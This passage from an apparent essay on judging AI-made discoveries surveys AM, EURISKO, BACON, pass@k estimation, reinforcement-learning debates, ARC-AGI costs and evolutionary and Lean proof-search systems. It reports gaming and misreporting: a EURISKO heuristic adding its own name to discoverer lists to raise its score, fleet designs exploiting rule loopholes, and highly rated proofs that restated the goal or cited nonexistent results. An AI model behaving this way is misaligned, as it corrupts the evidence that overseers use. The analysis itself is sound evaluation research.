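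The chapter also sets a strict test of novelty. An idea counts as new only if neither the author nor the user of the program knew it beforehand, because an author who already knows an idea may unconsciously write heuristics that lead to it. By this test, AM produced two new ideas. One was a class of numbers with more divisors than any smaller number. Lenat had thought the topic unpromising, but AM kept working on it and found a regularity in how these numbers factor. It later turned out that the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined the same numbers and found the same regularity in 1915.

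According to the chapter, all of AM's reported discoveries came from runs without human guidance, but a person had to develop the best ideas by hand before they led to interesting results. Both claims can be true because the search ran unguided and a person then chose which of its ideas deserved further work.

### The published account and the code

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used Lenat's program AM as a case study in poor research practice, calling its techniques "somewhat obscure" despite its impressive performance. They compared the general description of AM in Lenat's thesis with the detailed list of rules and found that the two did not match. If the simple mechanism in the description did not produce AM's results, readers could not tell what did.

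Lenat conceded many of the details. Several rules listed separately in print were often one large piece of code, so AM had about 150 rules rather than 243, and some were very big. Lenat maintained that the published account described the program's overall control correctly but fell short on the rules. This matters for assigning credit because a large rule with special-purpose code can contain much of a discovery.

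Outsiders could do little to settle the dispute. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success for showing new and interesting behaviour, but a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded or failed. Copies of the programs then disappeared for decades. In November 2023, after Lenat's death, White_Flame announced in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the files had been found in an archive of Stanford's old computer system. Another programmer has since run EURISKO with almost no changes, so people can now test some of the old claims directly.

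### Why random changes to Lisp made sense

Lenat and Brown replied in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, directly after Ritchie and Hanna's article in the same journal. They gave AM's heuristics less credit than before and gave more to the way the program represented concepts. Lenat's paper on EURISKO sets out the argument in detail.

AM stored each concept as a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of the concept. The test for a set of sets, for instance, checked that a thing was a set and that each of its elements was also a set. AM could generalise this concept by replacing "set" with "list" in the code, which produced a test for lists of lists. AM did not need to understand either concept, because a small change to a short Lisp program often yields another meaningful piece of mathematics. Lenat concluded that AM had been searching through short Lisp programs,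 among which useful concepts were common, and that its success looked "much more like a fluke".

Two later observations support this explanation. As AM went on, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same kinds of change produced good concepts less often. Lenat then tried to discover new heuristics by applying AM's methods to existing ones. The heuristics were large blocks of code, and the altered versions were nearly always useless. He spent several years splitting them into many small labelled parts, which reduced the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. AM's methods then again produced a high share of useful results.

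That is close to a controlled comparison, since the operations stayed much the same while the representation changed. Lenat gives no success rates for the two versions, and the project changed in other ways over those years. Still, the explanation is plausible, and it implies that much of AM's guidance came from Lisp, which John McCarthy had designed with mathematics in mind. Google DeepMind's more recent FunSearch and AlphaEvolve also search by rewriting programs, using a language model to make the changes.

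### EURISKO and the fleet tournament

EURISKO, the successor to AM, could revise its own heuristics. Its most famous result came from a tournament of the science-fiction game Traveller, in which players designed a fleet of warships on a budget of a trillion credits. The rules filled about 200 pages. Lenat added 146 concepts to the program by hand to describe ships, weapons, damage and battles, and supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships similar to what most players would enter.

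EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and compared them to find differences that might explain the result. It used these differences to propose design rules, checked the rules against past battles, and designed more fleets to decide between those that remained. The first changes were random, but the surviving rules guided later ones. Patterns soon emerged, such as fleets doing better with more ships, smaller ships and heavier armour.

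The final fleet, which won the 1981 tournament, had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most opponents had about twenty large ships. In the first exchange of fire, they typically destroyed about 15 of EURISKO's ships and lost 5 of their own, and at that rate they would run out of ships first. EURISKO won again in 1982 with a very different fleet, after the organisers had changed the rules.

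EURISKO ran overnight, and each morning Lenat removed heuristics that seemed wrong and rewarded those that seemed good. He credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO, and thought neither could have won alone. That split was an impression. To measure it, he would have had to run the program for the same time without the morning edits and enter that fleet too.

The amount of search is easier to bound. A ship had about 50 parameters with roughly ten possible values each, which allows about 10^50 designs. EURISKO used 1,300 hours of computing time, and each simulated battle took between 2 and 30 minutes, so it can have run at most about 39,000 battles, far too few to sample the whole space. This doesn't show that its heuristics were powerful, because nobody knows how common winning fleets were or how well random changes would have done with the same number of battles. A less extreme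 fleet of the same kind took second place in 1981, so at least one human player had found a similar idea.

Lenat reported one informal comparison from a simulation of evolution. The simulated animals hardly improved when their mutations were random, but improved quickly when heuristics guided the mutations. The paper gives no figures for this comparison.

The winning designs mostly exploited oddities in the rules. For instance, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat acknowledged that such findings had little to do with real naval design. The designs were new and they won, but they were evidence of EURISKO's ability to find weaknesses in a simulator, which is a narrower skill than designing warships.

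EURISKO's scoring also had a weakness. One of its new heuristics quickly reached almost the highest possible worth, and Lenat's team found that it did so by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of valuable new conjectures. The program's records of which rules had been useful were therefore unreliable evidence of how it had made its discoveries.

In another project, EURISKO designed microscopic electronic devices, and a person changed the representation partway through. The program began by combining materials and electric fields, but the engineer James Gibbons decided that this was too low a level, and the team switched to paths that conduct current. Heuristics that favoured symmetry then almost immediately produced a simple and powerful device. About one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting, but that rate depended on what counted as a candidate, which Gibbons had helped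 to decide.

### BACON and Kepler's third law

BACON, which Pat Langley developed with Herbert Simon and others, looked for laws in tables of numbers. Its simplest version relied on three main rules. If two quantities rose together, the program computed their ratio. If one rose as the other fell, it computed their product. If a quantity stayed nearly constant, the program proposed that constancy as a law.

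Kepler's third law relates a planet's average distance from the sun, D, to the time it takes to go round, P. With D measured in units of the earth's distance and P in years, the procedure runs as follows:

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
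| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 29.46 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

Distance (D) and period (P) rise together, so BACON forms the ratio D/P. That ratio falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies the two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies those two and gets D³/P². This value is constant, which is Kepler's law that the cube of the distance is proportional to the square of the period.

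An obvious objection is that people had chosen the two columns. Tabulating distance from the sun is natural only for someone who already puts the sun at the centre. Kepler had also looked for the pattern elsewhere. In 1596 he tried to explain the spacing of the planets with nested geometric solids, and he didn't find the third law until 1618.

A rough count suggests that the choice of columns and of the family of formulas had removed nearly all the alternatives before BACON began its search. Suppose the law multiplies some power of D by some power of P, with whole-number exponents between −3 and 3. If we count a formula and its reciprocal as one, there are 24 possibilities, and only D³/P² is constant. Finding it by trying them in random order would take about 12 attempts on average. BACON's heuristics found it on the third, which reduced the number of attempts by a factor of about four, or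 2 bits.

In 1990, Yulin Qin and Simon gave the same problem to 14 students. They provided the distances and periods but did not say what the numbers represented or where they came from. Four students found Kepler's law and a fifth came close. The students thought aloud as they worked, and the recordings showed them searching through possible formulas with heuristics similar to BACON's. Qin and Simon concluded that finding the law from these data took no creative process beyond ordinary problem solving.

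The experiment is good evidence that BACON's procedure resembles how some people fit a formula to numbers. It also strengthens the objection, because if more than a quarter of a group of students can find the law in a laboratory session, the step they performed was probably not what occupied Kepler for two decades. Like a hint in the experiments on analogy, the two unlabelled columns removed the part of the problem where most people would have failed.

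### Who builds the representation

In *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) extended this objection to much of AI research, with BACON as one of their main examples. They used the term "high-level perception" for the way people make sense of a situation by picking out what matters in it. They argued that programs give a distorted picture of human thought when they skip this process by starting from hand-written descriptions. They also rejected the idea that the missing ability could be added later as a separate part because, in their view, perception cannot be separated from the rest of thinking even in principle.

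Their other main target was SME, a program that implements Gentner's structure-mapping theory of analogy by finding the best match between two descriptions. The critics complained that the descriptions were very small and already contained only the relevant facts. They preferred Copycat, a program for letter-string puzzles that builds its description of the strings while it compares them.

In *Analogy just looks like high level perception* (1998), Forbus, Gentner and colleagues replied that SME's input descriptions usually included irrelevant facts and misleading matches, and that other programs had written some of them for other purposes. They also pointed out that Copycat depends on a hand-made table of which concepts may stand in for one another, with weights that its designers set in advance. Copycat therefore couldn't match kinds of statement its designers had not foreseen.

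Their best counterexample was PHINEAS, a program that uses SME to learn about physics. In one test, PHINEAS received a description of how temperatures change when someone puts a hot brick in cold water. It had no theory of heat, so it searched its memory for similar behaviour and found a case in which liquid flows through a pipe between two containers until the pressures are equal. SME matched temperature with pressure, and PHINEAS proposed a new process like liquid flow. To work out what corresponded to the pipe, it used its background knowledge that a pipe is a kind of connection and that an object immersed in a liquid touches it. Finally, it simulated the new process to check that it explained the temperatures.

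PHINEAS shows that a program can build part of a representation by alternating between matching and reasoning, which answers the claim that the two are inseparable well. It answers the complaint about hand-coding less well, because people still supplied the vocabulary in which heating and flowing look alike. Forbus and colleagues also conceded that, as a model of human thought, PHINEAS was least realistic in how it retrieved old cases. They denied that SME had "discovered" the analogy between the atom and the solar system. In their view, discovering an analogy includes thinking of the source, and SME only maps two cases that it already has. An evaluator can accept that standard for discovery without taking a side in the dispute over perception.

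### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson made a cross-field discovery without using analogy. He proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, who have attacks in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow, usually in response to cold. He had found the two halves of the argument in separate groups of medical articles that rarely cited each other.

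The procedure has become known as the A-B-C method. Here C is the disease, B is a condition that goes with it, and A is something that affects that condition:

1. Search for articles about C. Articles on Raynaud's syndrome reported that patients' blood tended to be unusually viscous, that their platelets clumped together easily, and that their vessels constricted too readily.
2. Search for anything that changes one of these B conditions. Articles on fish oil reported that it made blood less viscous, reduced clumping and relaxed vessels.
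3. Remove every A that the literature already connects with C.
4. Read the remaining pairs of articles and judge whether the two claims fit together.

In 1989, Ralph DiGiacomo and colleagues published a controlled trial in which 32 patients took either fish oil or olive oil. Among patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease, fish oil delayed attacks when they put their hands in cold water. At one or more follow-up visits, the researchers could not provoke an attack in 5 of the 11 patients in this group who took fish oil, compared with 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease did not benefit. The trial was small, but it supported Swanson's prediction for one group of patients.

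Swanson's method chains together published findings that A affects B and that B contributes to C. It involves no structure mapping, so a program can connect distant fields by searching lists of shared terms, provided that someone or something can judge the resulting candidates.

The results depend heavily on that judgement. If a disease has 50 associated conditions and each condition has 100 substances that affect it, the search returns up to 5,000 chains, most of them trivial, already known or wrong. Many B terms, such as "blood", connect almost everything with everything. Later programs automated the searching and ranking, and their developers often tested them on whether they could recover the fish-oil link. Recovering a known link is a weaker test than making the original discovery, because the developers know which answer should come near the top and can adjust the ranking until it does.

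### Questions for an evaluator

These disputes raised four questions for evaluators, which also apply to the agent that designed pools for blood tests. The first is who chose the representation. If the laboratory's prompt asked for tables with every sample in exactly four pools, the staff supplied part of the guidance. An evaluator could check for this instruction in the prompts and the scaffold's code, remove it, and run the agent again.

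Another question is who set the goal. The laboratory chose it in that example, and that choice made an exact checker possible. An agent that had proposed the problem itself would deserve credit for more than the table. AM did set its own tasks, but it used scores and heuristics that Lenat had written.

The evaluator should also ask who picked the output worth reporting. If the agent returned 200 unranked ideas and a specialist noticed the one good design, the specialist supplied nearly 8 bits of information. Finally, the evaluator should ask what people threw away, including failed runs, abandoned problems and deleted rules. Only the complete output shows this, which is why Lenat's count of AM's failures is so useful.

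## Success rates, attempt counts and unsolved problems

A laboratory can announce that its agent has solved a problem without saying how many attempts the agent made at it or how many other problems it failed to solve. An agent that succeeds once in a thousand attempts, like the one in the blood-testing example, will probably succeed at least once in 3,000 attempts at a single problem, and is just as likely to do so if it attempts 3,000 equally hard problems once each. The two announcements would look the same, but only the first shows that the agent can solve a problem chosen in advance, given enough attempts.

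An announcement can also leave out wrong answers. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood pointed out that the result does not show how often AI had wrongly claimed to have a proof.

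### Estimating pass@k

An evaluator rarely knows an agent's true chance of success and has to estimate it from a sample. The standard method comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex. The evaluator runs n attempts, counts the c that succeed, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

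where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success.

Suppose 2 of 100 attempts succeed and the evaluator wants pass@10. A random group of ten attempts excludes the first success with probability 90/100 and, given that, excludes the second with probability 89/99. The product is 0.809, so pass@10 is about 19%.

Chen and colleagues show that computing 1 − 0.98^10 from the observed 2%, which gives 18.3%, is a shortcut that underestimates on average. The difference from the proper formula is small here but grows when n is close to k. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) adds that the proper formula needs independent attempts and a reasonably large n relative to k. An agent that keeps notes on its failures breaks the first condition, so the evaluator should start every attempt in a fresh session.

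If no attempt succeeds, the formula gives zero for every k, even though the agent might solve the problem with more attempts. At the 95% confidence level, a hundred failures are compatible with a success rate of almost 3%, and it takes about 3,000 failures to rule out a rate of one in a thousand.

Benchmark reports give pass@k as an average over many problems, which hides how much the problems differ. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. Its chance of solving a problem in one attempt was 90%, 17% and 0.5% for three example problems. If the chance had been 28.8% for every problem, 100 attempts at each would have solved practically all of them.

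### More attempts in place of a better model

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave weak models many attempts at each problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, one model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. A much smaller model, Gemma-2B, solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one attempt at each and 7.1% with 10,000.

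These gains depend on a good checker. On the MATH set of mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of problems in 100 attempts and for 98.4% in 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to pick one answer per problem without knowing which was correct, by taking the most common answer and by using a second model to score the answers. The share of problems answered correctly rose at best from 40.5% with 100 attempts to 41.4% with 10,000, so these methods missed nearly all the additional correct answers.

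The checker also has to be hard to pass by luck. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, rose from 0.27% on MATH with one attempt per problem to 57% with 10,000. Only the final answer was checked, and it is often a short number, so many of these successes were probably guesses. On the programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass, every Pythia model scored zero even after 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suggest that these models were trained on too little code.

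### Whether training adds solutions or makes old ones likelier

Attempt counts are also central to a dispute about how models learn to reason. Developers first train a base model to predict text. Many then use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems, a checker marks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This training clearly raises the success rate on a single attempt. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether it also lets models solve problems they could not solve before.

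"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve almost every problem that its trained version could.

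If this is right, much of the trial and error that a base model would need at test time has already happened during training. Suppose training cuts the expected number of attempts needed to solve a problem from 100 to 2. Measured by attempt counts, the trained model would have more than 5 extra bits of guidance. That measurement would be correct, but the base model could already produce the solution.

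Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) objected in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k gives credit for correct answers reached through bad reasoning. They had another language model judge the reasoning, and counted an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. On this measure, the trained model they tested scored higher than its base model at every k up to 1,024.

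Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some of the solutions themselves. Of the 25 hardest school-mathematics problems that a base model solved, 24 had at least one sound solution, as did 5 of 6 harder competition problems. These samples are small, but Wen and colleagues relied on a judge that can also make mistakes. Programming is a better test because guesswork almost never passes a full set of unit tests, and Yue and colleagues found the same crossover there. However, Wen and colleagues cite another team whose trained model kept its lead on more recent programming problems.

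*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why ordinary training adds so little. Common methods score each attempt against the average of a group of attempts at the same problem. If the whole group fails, every attempt equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ordinary training lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points. Cai and colleagues then added a teacher model's worked solutions to 20 hard problems per round, followed by more reinforcement learning, and pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above the base models. The new solutions may therefore have come partly from the teacher. Yue and colleagues had also found that a model could gain new solutions by learning from a stronger model's written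 reasoning.

The evidence on combining skills is mixed. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained a model on chains of three to five algebra problems that it could already solve one at a time. Reinforcement learning helped only if earlier training had included some two-part chains. But in an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, models learned new combinations through reinforcement learning alone. In *Primitives and Paths* (2026), Qu argues that the outcome depends on whether the base model ever produces a complete solution and whether it can carry out the separate steps. In Qu's own experiments with three small models, mastering every step was not enough if no complete solution turned up during training.

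Training can also make rare solutions harder to find. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves that, in a simplified model of training, if each method is the only one that works on certain problems, every gain in pass@1 lowers success on some problem. Suppose only method A solves 80 of 100 problems, only method B solves the other 20, and a model picks each method half the time. Its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@10 is 99.9%. If training makes it pick A 99% of the time, pass@1 rises to 79% but pass@10 falls to 82%. The theorem fails if one method is at least as good as the others on every problem. Nobody knows how closely a real model's methods fit Liu's assumption.

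An evaluator can apply the same test to a discovery by giving the base model many attempts at the problem. A success would show that training had only made an available solution more likely. In one test in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small model solved 29 school-mathematics problems on its first try only after training, but its base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. A failure would show much less because, as Qu notes, no finite sample can distinguish a tiny probability from zero. Most of these studies used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so they are weak evidence about the systems behind the discoveries of 2026.

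### Buying a higher score on ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles designed to test whether a system can adapt to something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to another grid. People find most of the puzzles easy, while early language models scored close to zero.

In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt had OpenAI's GPT-4o write around 8,000 Python programs per ARC-AGI puzzle and selected among them by whether they reproduced the puzzle's examples. Greenblatt reports in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* that this solved 50% of the public test puzzles. The method also used detailed prompts and had the model revise some programs, so the number of samples does not account for the whole result. Still, GPT-4o scored only 9% on public puzzles when it answered directly, according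 to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize, which runs the competition, also noted that brute force without AI could solve at least half of the puzzles. A score of 50% was therefore poor evidence of the ability the puzzles were meant to measure.

OpenAI's o3 did much better in December 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives its results on 100 puzzles that were not public:

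| Samples per puzzle | Score | Cost per puzzle | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | $26 | 33.5 million |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 | 5.7 billion |

o3's larger run solved about 12 more puzzles than its smaller run, at an extra cost of roughly $38,000 each. ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 per puzzle. But six samples per puzzle were enough for most of o3's score, so it was clearly doing something better than Greenblatt's method of sampling thousands of programs.

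o3 could still have been doing a lot of search within each sample. Dividing the tokens by the number of samples gives about 56,000 tokens per sample, which is enough to try many ideas and drop them. ARC Prize suspected that o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning with help from a model that evaluated them, but called this speculation because OpenAI had not explained how the system worked. OpenAI had also trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not yet tested a version without that training.

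ARC Prize then required reported results to include efficiency. In the latest version of its test, agents explore interactive environments. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each score against cost per task and shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Cost is a useful measure because it includes both separate samples and long chains of reasoning, but it is not stable. ARC Prize later revised its o3 figures to use the prices of other OpenAI models. A laboratory should therefore report tokens as well as dollars.

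### Going through whole lists of problems

In the commentary on the unit distance proof, the mathematician Daniel Litt wrote that people choose a few questions and try to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous AI mathematics had come from "trawling through entire problem lists" and solving some of the problems.

One popular list of problems is the website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects those posed by Erdős. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes two efforts by teams at Google DeepMind. In January 2026, one team reported that it had used Gemini to go through 700 problems marked as open, solving four and finding forgotten solutions to nine more. In May, another team reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. If that means $300 for each problem attempted, each solution cost nearly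 $12,000. Readers can calculate the success rates, 0.6% and 2.5%, only because both teams reported the total number of problems as well as the number solved.

A low success rate is ambiguous even when the totals are known. Rybin (2026) estimated in *On LLM Math Capabilities* that GPT-5.5-Pro solved minor open problems in one shot 0.4% of the time. Rybin asked whether such models can solve 0.4% of open problems or have a 0.4% chance of solving any open problem, and answered "mostly the former", adding that more experiments were needed.

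Retrying the failed problems would show whether an agent can solve only certain problems or has a small chance on every problem. Suppose it tries 1,000 problems once each and solves four. If those four were the only ones it could solve, ten more tries at each of the other 996 will solve none of them. If every problem has a 0.4% chance, ten more tries at each will solve 1 − 0.996^10, or about 3.9%, of the failures. An intermediate case is also possible, such as a one-in-five chance on 20 of the problems and no chance on the rest.

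| Which problems the agent can solve | Solved in the first run | Added by 10 more tries at each failure | Added by 100 more tries at each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 problems, every time | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 problems, one time in five | 4 | about 14 | 16 |
| All 1,000 problems, one time in 250 | 4 | about 39 | about 329 |

Ten more attempts at each of the 996 unsolved problems would take 9,960 runs. An evaluator with less money can start by rerunning the four solved problems. The agent must not have access to its earlier solutions during these reruns. Ten attempts at each problem would give 40 successes out of 40 in the first row, about 8 in the second, and most likely none in the third. This takes only 40 runs, but it doesn't show how many of the other problems the agent could solve.

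The answer affects how people should use the agent. In the last row, a laboratory could pick almost any problem on the list and expect to solve it after about 250 attempts, if it could check the results. In the first row, more attempts would waste money, and the laboratory would do better to look for more problems of the kind the agent can solve.

The reruns should use the original prompt, since different wording can change the success rate. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who gave batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2, found that it made little progress if they told it the answer was unknown, so they learned to make the problems sound easier than they were. A model that seems unable to solve a problem with one prompt may have a reasonable chance with another.

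### What a laboratory would have to disclose

To make a success rate meaningful, a laboratory would have to publish the full list of problems its agent tried, ideally fixed before the first run, and the number of attempts at each. It would also have to publish the prompts, any changes to them between attempts, and the number of wrong solutions somebody had to reject. If it picked one success out of many for the announcement, it should say how. For evolutionary scaffolds, which build new candidates from earlier ones, it would need to report how many candidates reached the checker, because the attempts are not independent.

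The laboratory must also define what counts as one attempt. Rybin thinks "Pro" models probably run between 5 and 100 copies of an ordinary model in parallel and combine their best ideas, although the companies have not published the details. Developers can add rounds of checking and revision, and tell different copies to try different branches of mathematics. With ten copies, ten rounds and ten suggested directions, an answer that the user sees as one successful attempt could come from a thousand chains of reasoning.

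If a laboratory discloses all this and its agent solves a problem on nearly every attempt with a single chain of reasoning, the success did not depend on a checker rejecting a long run of failed candidates. The agent may still have remembered the solution. Rerunning the successes cannot rule this out, because the agent would reproduce remembered solutions more reliably than any others. The nine forgotten solutions that the DeepMind team found show that a problem marked as open may already have a published answer.

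A high success rate doesn't rule out search inside the chain of thought either. OpenAI's model produced the mathematics of its unit distance proof in one shot, but Arul Shankar, another of the commentators, observed that the model tried "a vast array of ideas" in its reasoning before finding the one that worked. According to Rybin, longer reasoning also tends to improve results more than additional parallel samples do. Developers therefore have good reason to move trial and error into the chain of thought, where attempt counts don't include it.

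An evaluator can test whether an agent tries many ideas within a single attempt by limiting the tokens per attempt and measuring how the success rate changes. If the agent still succeeds with few tokens, it can't be trying many ideas in writing. If it fails, the cause is less clear, because an agent that already knows which approach to use may still need thousands of tokens to write out a long proof.

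## Equal-budget baselines and the removal of parts

An evaluator can learn what an agent's success depends on by limiting its tokens. An evaluator with access to the whole system can also replace one part with something cruder, keep the amount of computation the same, and measure how much worse the results get. Researchers call this an ablation. A related test, the equal-budget baseline, gives a much simpler method the same money, time or number of trials as the full system.

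In the blood-testing example, the evaluator could replace the language model with a short program that puts every sample into four randomly chosen pools. One in 10,000 of these random designs works, so a thousand of them would include a working one about 10% of the time. The agent's rate is 63%, and the difference between the two rates is an estimate of what the model contributes.

### The loop in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

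Many tests of this kind concern evolutionary scaffolds, a design that Google DeepMind established with FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025). These systems search for a program that produces the answer, not for the answer itself. One of AlphaEvolve's problems was to fit 26 circles into a unit square without overlaps so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A candidate is a program that outputs the centres and radii, and the loop runs roughly as follows:

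1. A store holds earlier programs and their scores. At the start it may contain only one simple program.
2. The scaffold picks programs from the store and puts them into a prompt with a description of the task.
3. The language model proposes a change to one of them or writes a new version.
4. The checker runs the new program, rejects it if any circles overlap, and otherwise adds up the radii.
5. The program goes into the store with its score. For the next prompt, the scaffold favours programs with high scores but also keeps some variety.

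An evaluator can replace each part separately:

| Part | Replacement | What a large loss would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | A weaker model or random edits | The model supplied much of the guidance |
| Store | Independent attempts from the same prompt | Building on earlier candidates mattered |
| Selection by score | A random choice among valid programs | The scores were steering the search |
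| Expert hints in the prompt | A bare statement of the problem | The people who wrote the prompt supplied part of the guidance |

*CodeEvolve*, a 2025 paper on an open-source system of this type, covers the first row. It reports that GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o4-mini all beat AlphaEvolve's published total on a circle-packing problem without retuning the prompts. The small model gpt-oss-20B fell short within the normal budget but also beat AlphaEvolve after 50 more rounds. Replacing the model therefore affected how much search the system needed more than it affected the final result.

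### Repeated sampling at the same cost

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested two baselines that keep little besides the model and the checker. In the simplest, the model writes many programs independently and the checker picks the best. A sequential version also shows the model a few earlier programs that ran successfully, chosen at random regardless of score. They compared both baselines with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, and with AIDE, a system built for machine-learning competitions.

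| Tasks | Budget for each method | Elaborate system | Independent sampling equal or better | Sequential sampling equal or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical bounds | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| 10 machine-learning competitions | 24 hours each | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 10 optimisation problems | 50 programs each | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The margins on the mathematical problems were mostly small. On one inequality, where higher is better, ShinkaEvolve reached 0.8955 and the baselines reached 0.8739 and 0.8795. On a problem about packing spheres in 11 dimensions, the baselines found an arrangement of 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve found one of 402, all far short of AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts, so its search method may not be the reason for the gap. Gideoni and colleagues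 ran ShinkaEvolve only once per mathematical problem, and a few lucky or unlucky runs could have changed the count. The results suggest that the store and the selection rules added little at these budgets, but they don't establish that plain sampling is better.

The prompt mattered more. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle problem includes the best known total and suggestions such as putting larger circles near the centre. The system matched its published result in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt that gave little beyond the problem itself. If only one of two competing systems receives such hints, a comparison will overstate what its search method contributed, because the hints came from people.

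The description of the problem could matter even more. For one inequality, where lower is better, every method improved the earlier bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions and was easier to optimise. Every method then reached 0.3482 for the same $20, an improvement about twenty times as large. A person had made the most valuable change by choosing a better representation, as with EURISKO's electronic devices.

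Extra search can do harm when the score is noisy. In another experiment, the systems designed scaffolds to help a small model answer competition mathematics questions. All of them, including independent sampling, picked designs that did worse on new questions than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. Each design was scored on a small number of questions, so the search tended to select designs that had scored well by chance.

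*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation for the modest value of the store. The 121 runs it covers, from four evolutionary systems and with 100 rounds each, made less use of their own history than the word "evolution" suggests. About 30% of the lines of code that the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same run. On the mathematical tasks, the best program was typically only six changes away from the starting program, and most of the other rounds went into branches that contributed nothing to it.

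### Simple and elaborate agents in Lean

Proof search has a much more reliable checker. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics, a compiler verifies every step of a proof. An author can leave a gap with the placeholder "sorry" and still check the rest. The proof is complete once the file compiles without placeholders.

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, the Google DeepMind system behind the nine Erdős solutions of May 2026. The system also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). In its basic version, several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro work separately, each revising a proof in response to the compiler's errors and leaving notes for the next round. The full version adds AlphaProof, a specialised prover that tries to fill individual gaps, and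 an evolutionary store of unfinished proofs.

Evolutionary search needs graded scores, but a proof either passes or fails. Tsoukalas and colleagues therefore had a cheaper model compare unfinished proofs for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and converted the results into chess-style ratings. Proofs could get high ratings without making real progress. The team found that many of the highest-rated attempts at problems the agent had failed to solve left the whole difficulty in a single unproved step, which restated the goal in slightly different words. Others relied on supposedly published results that did not exist.

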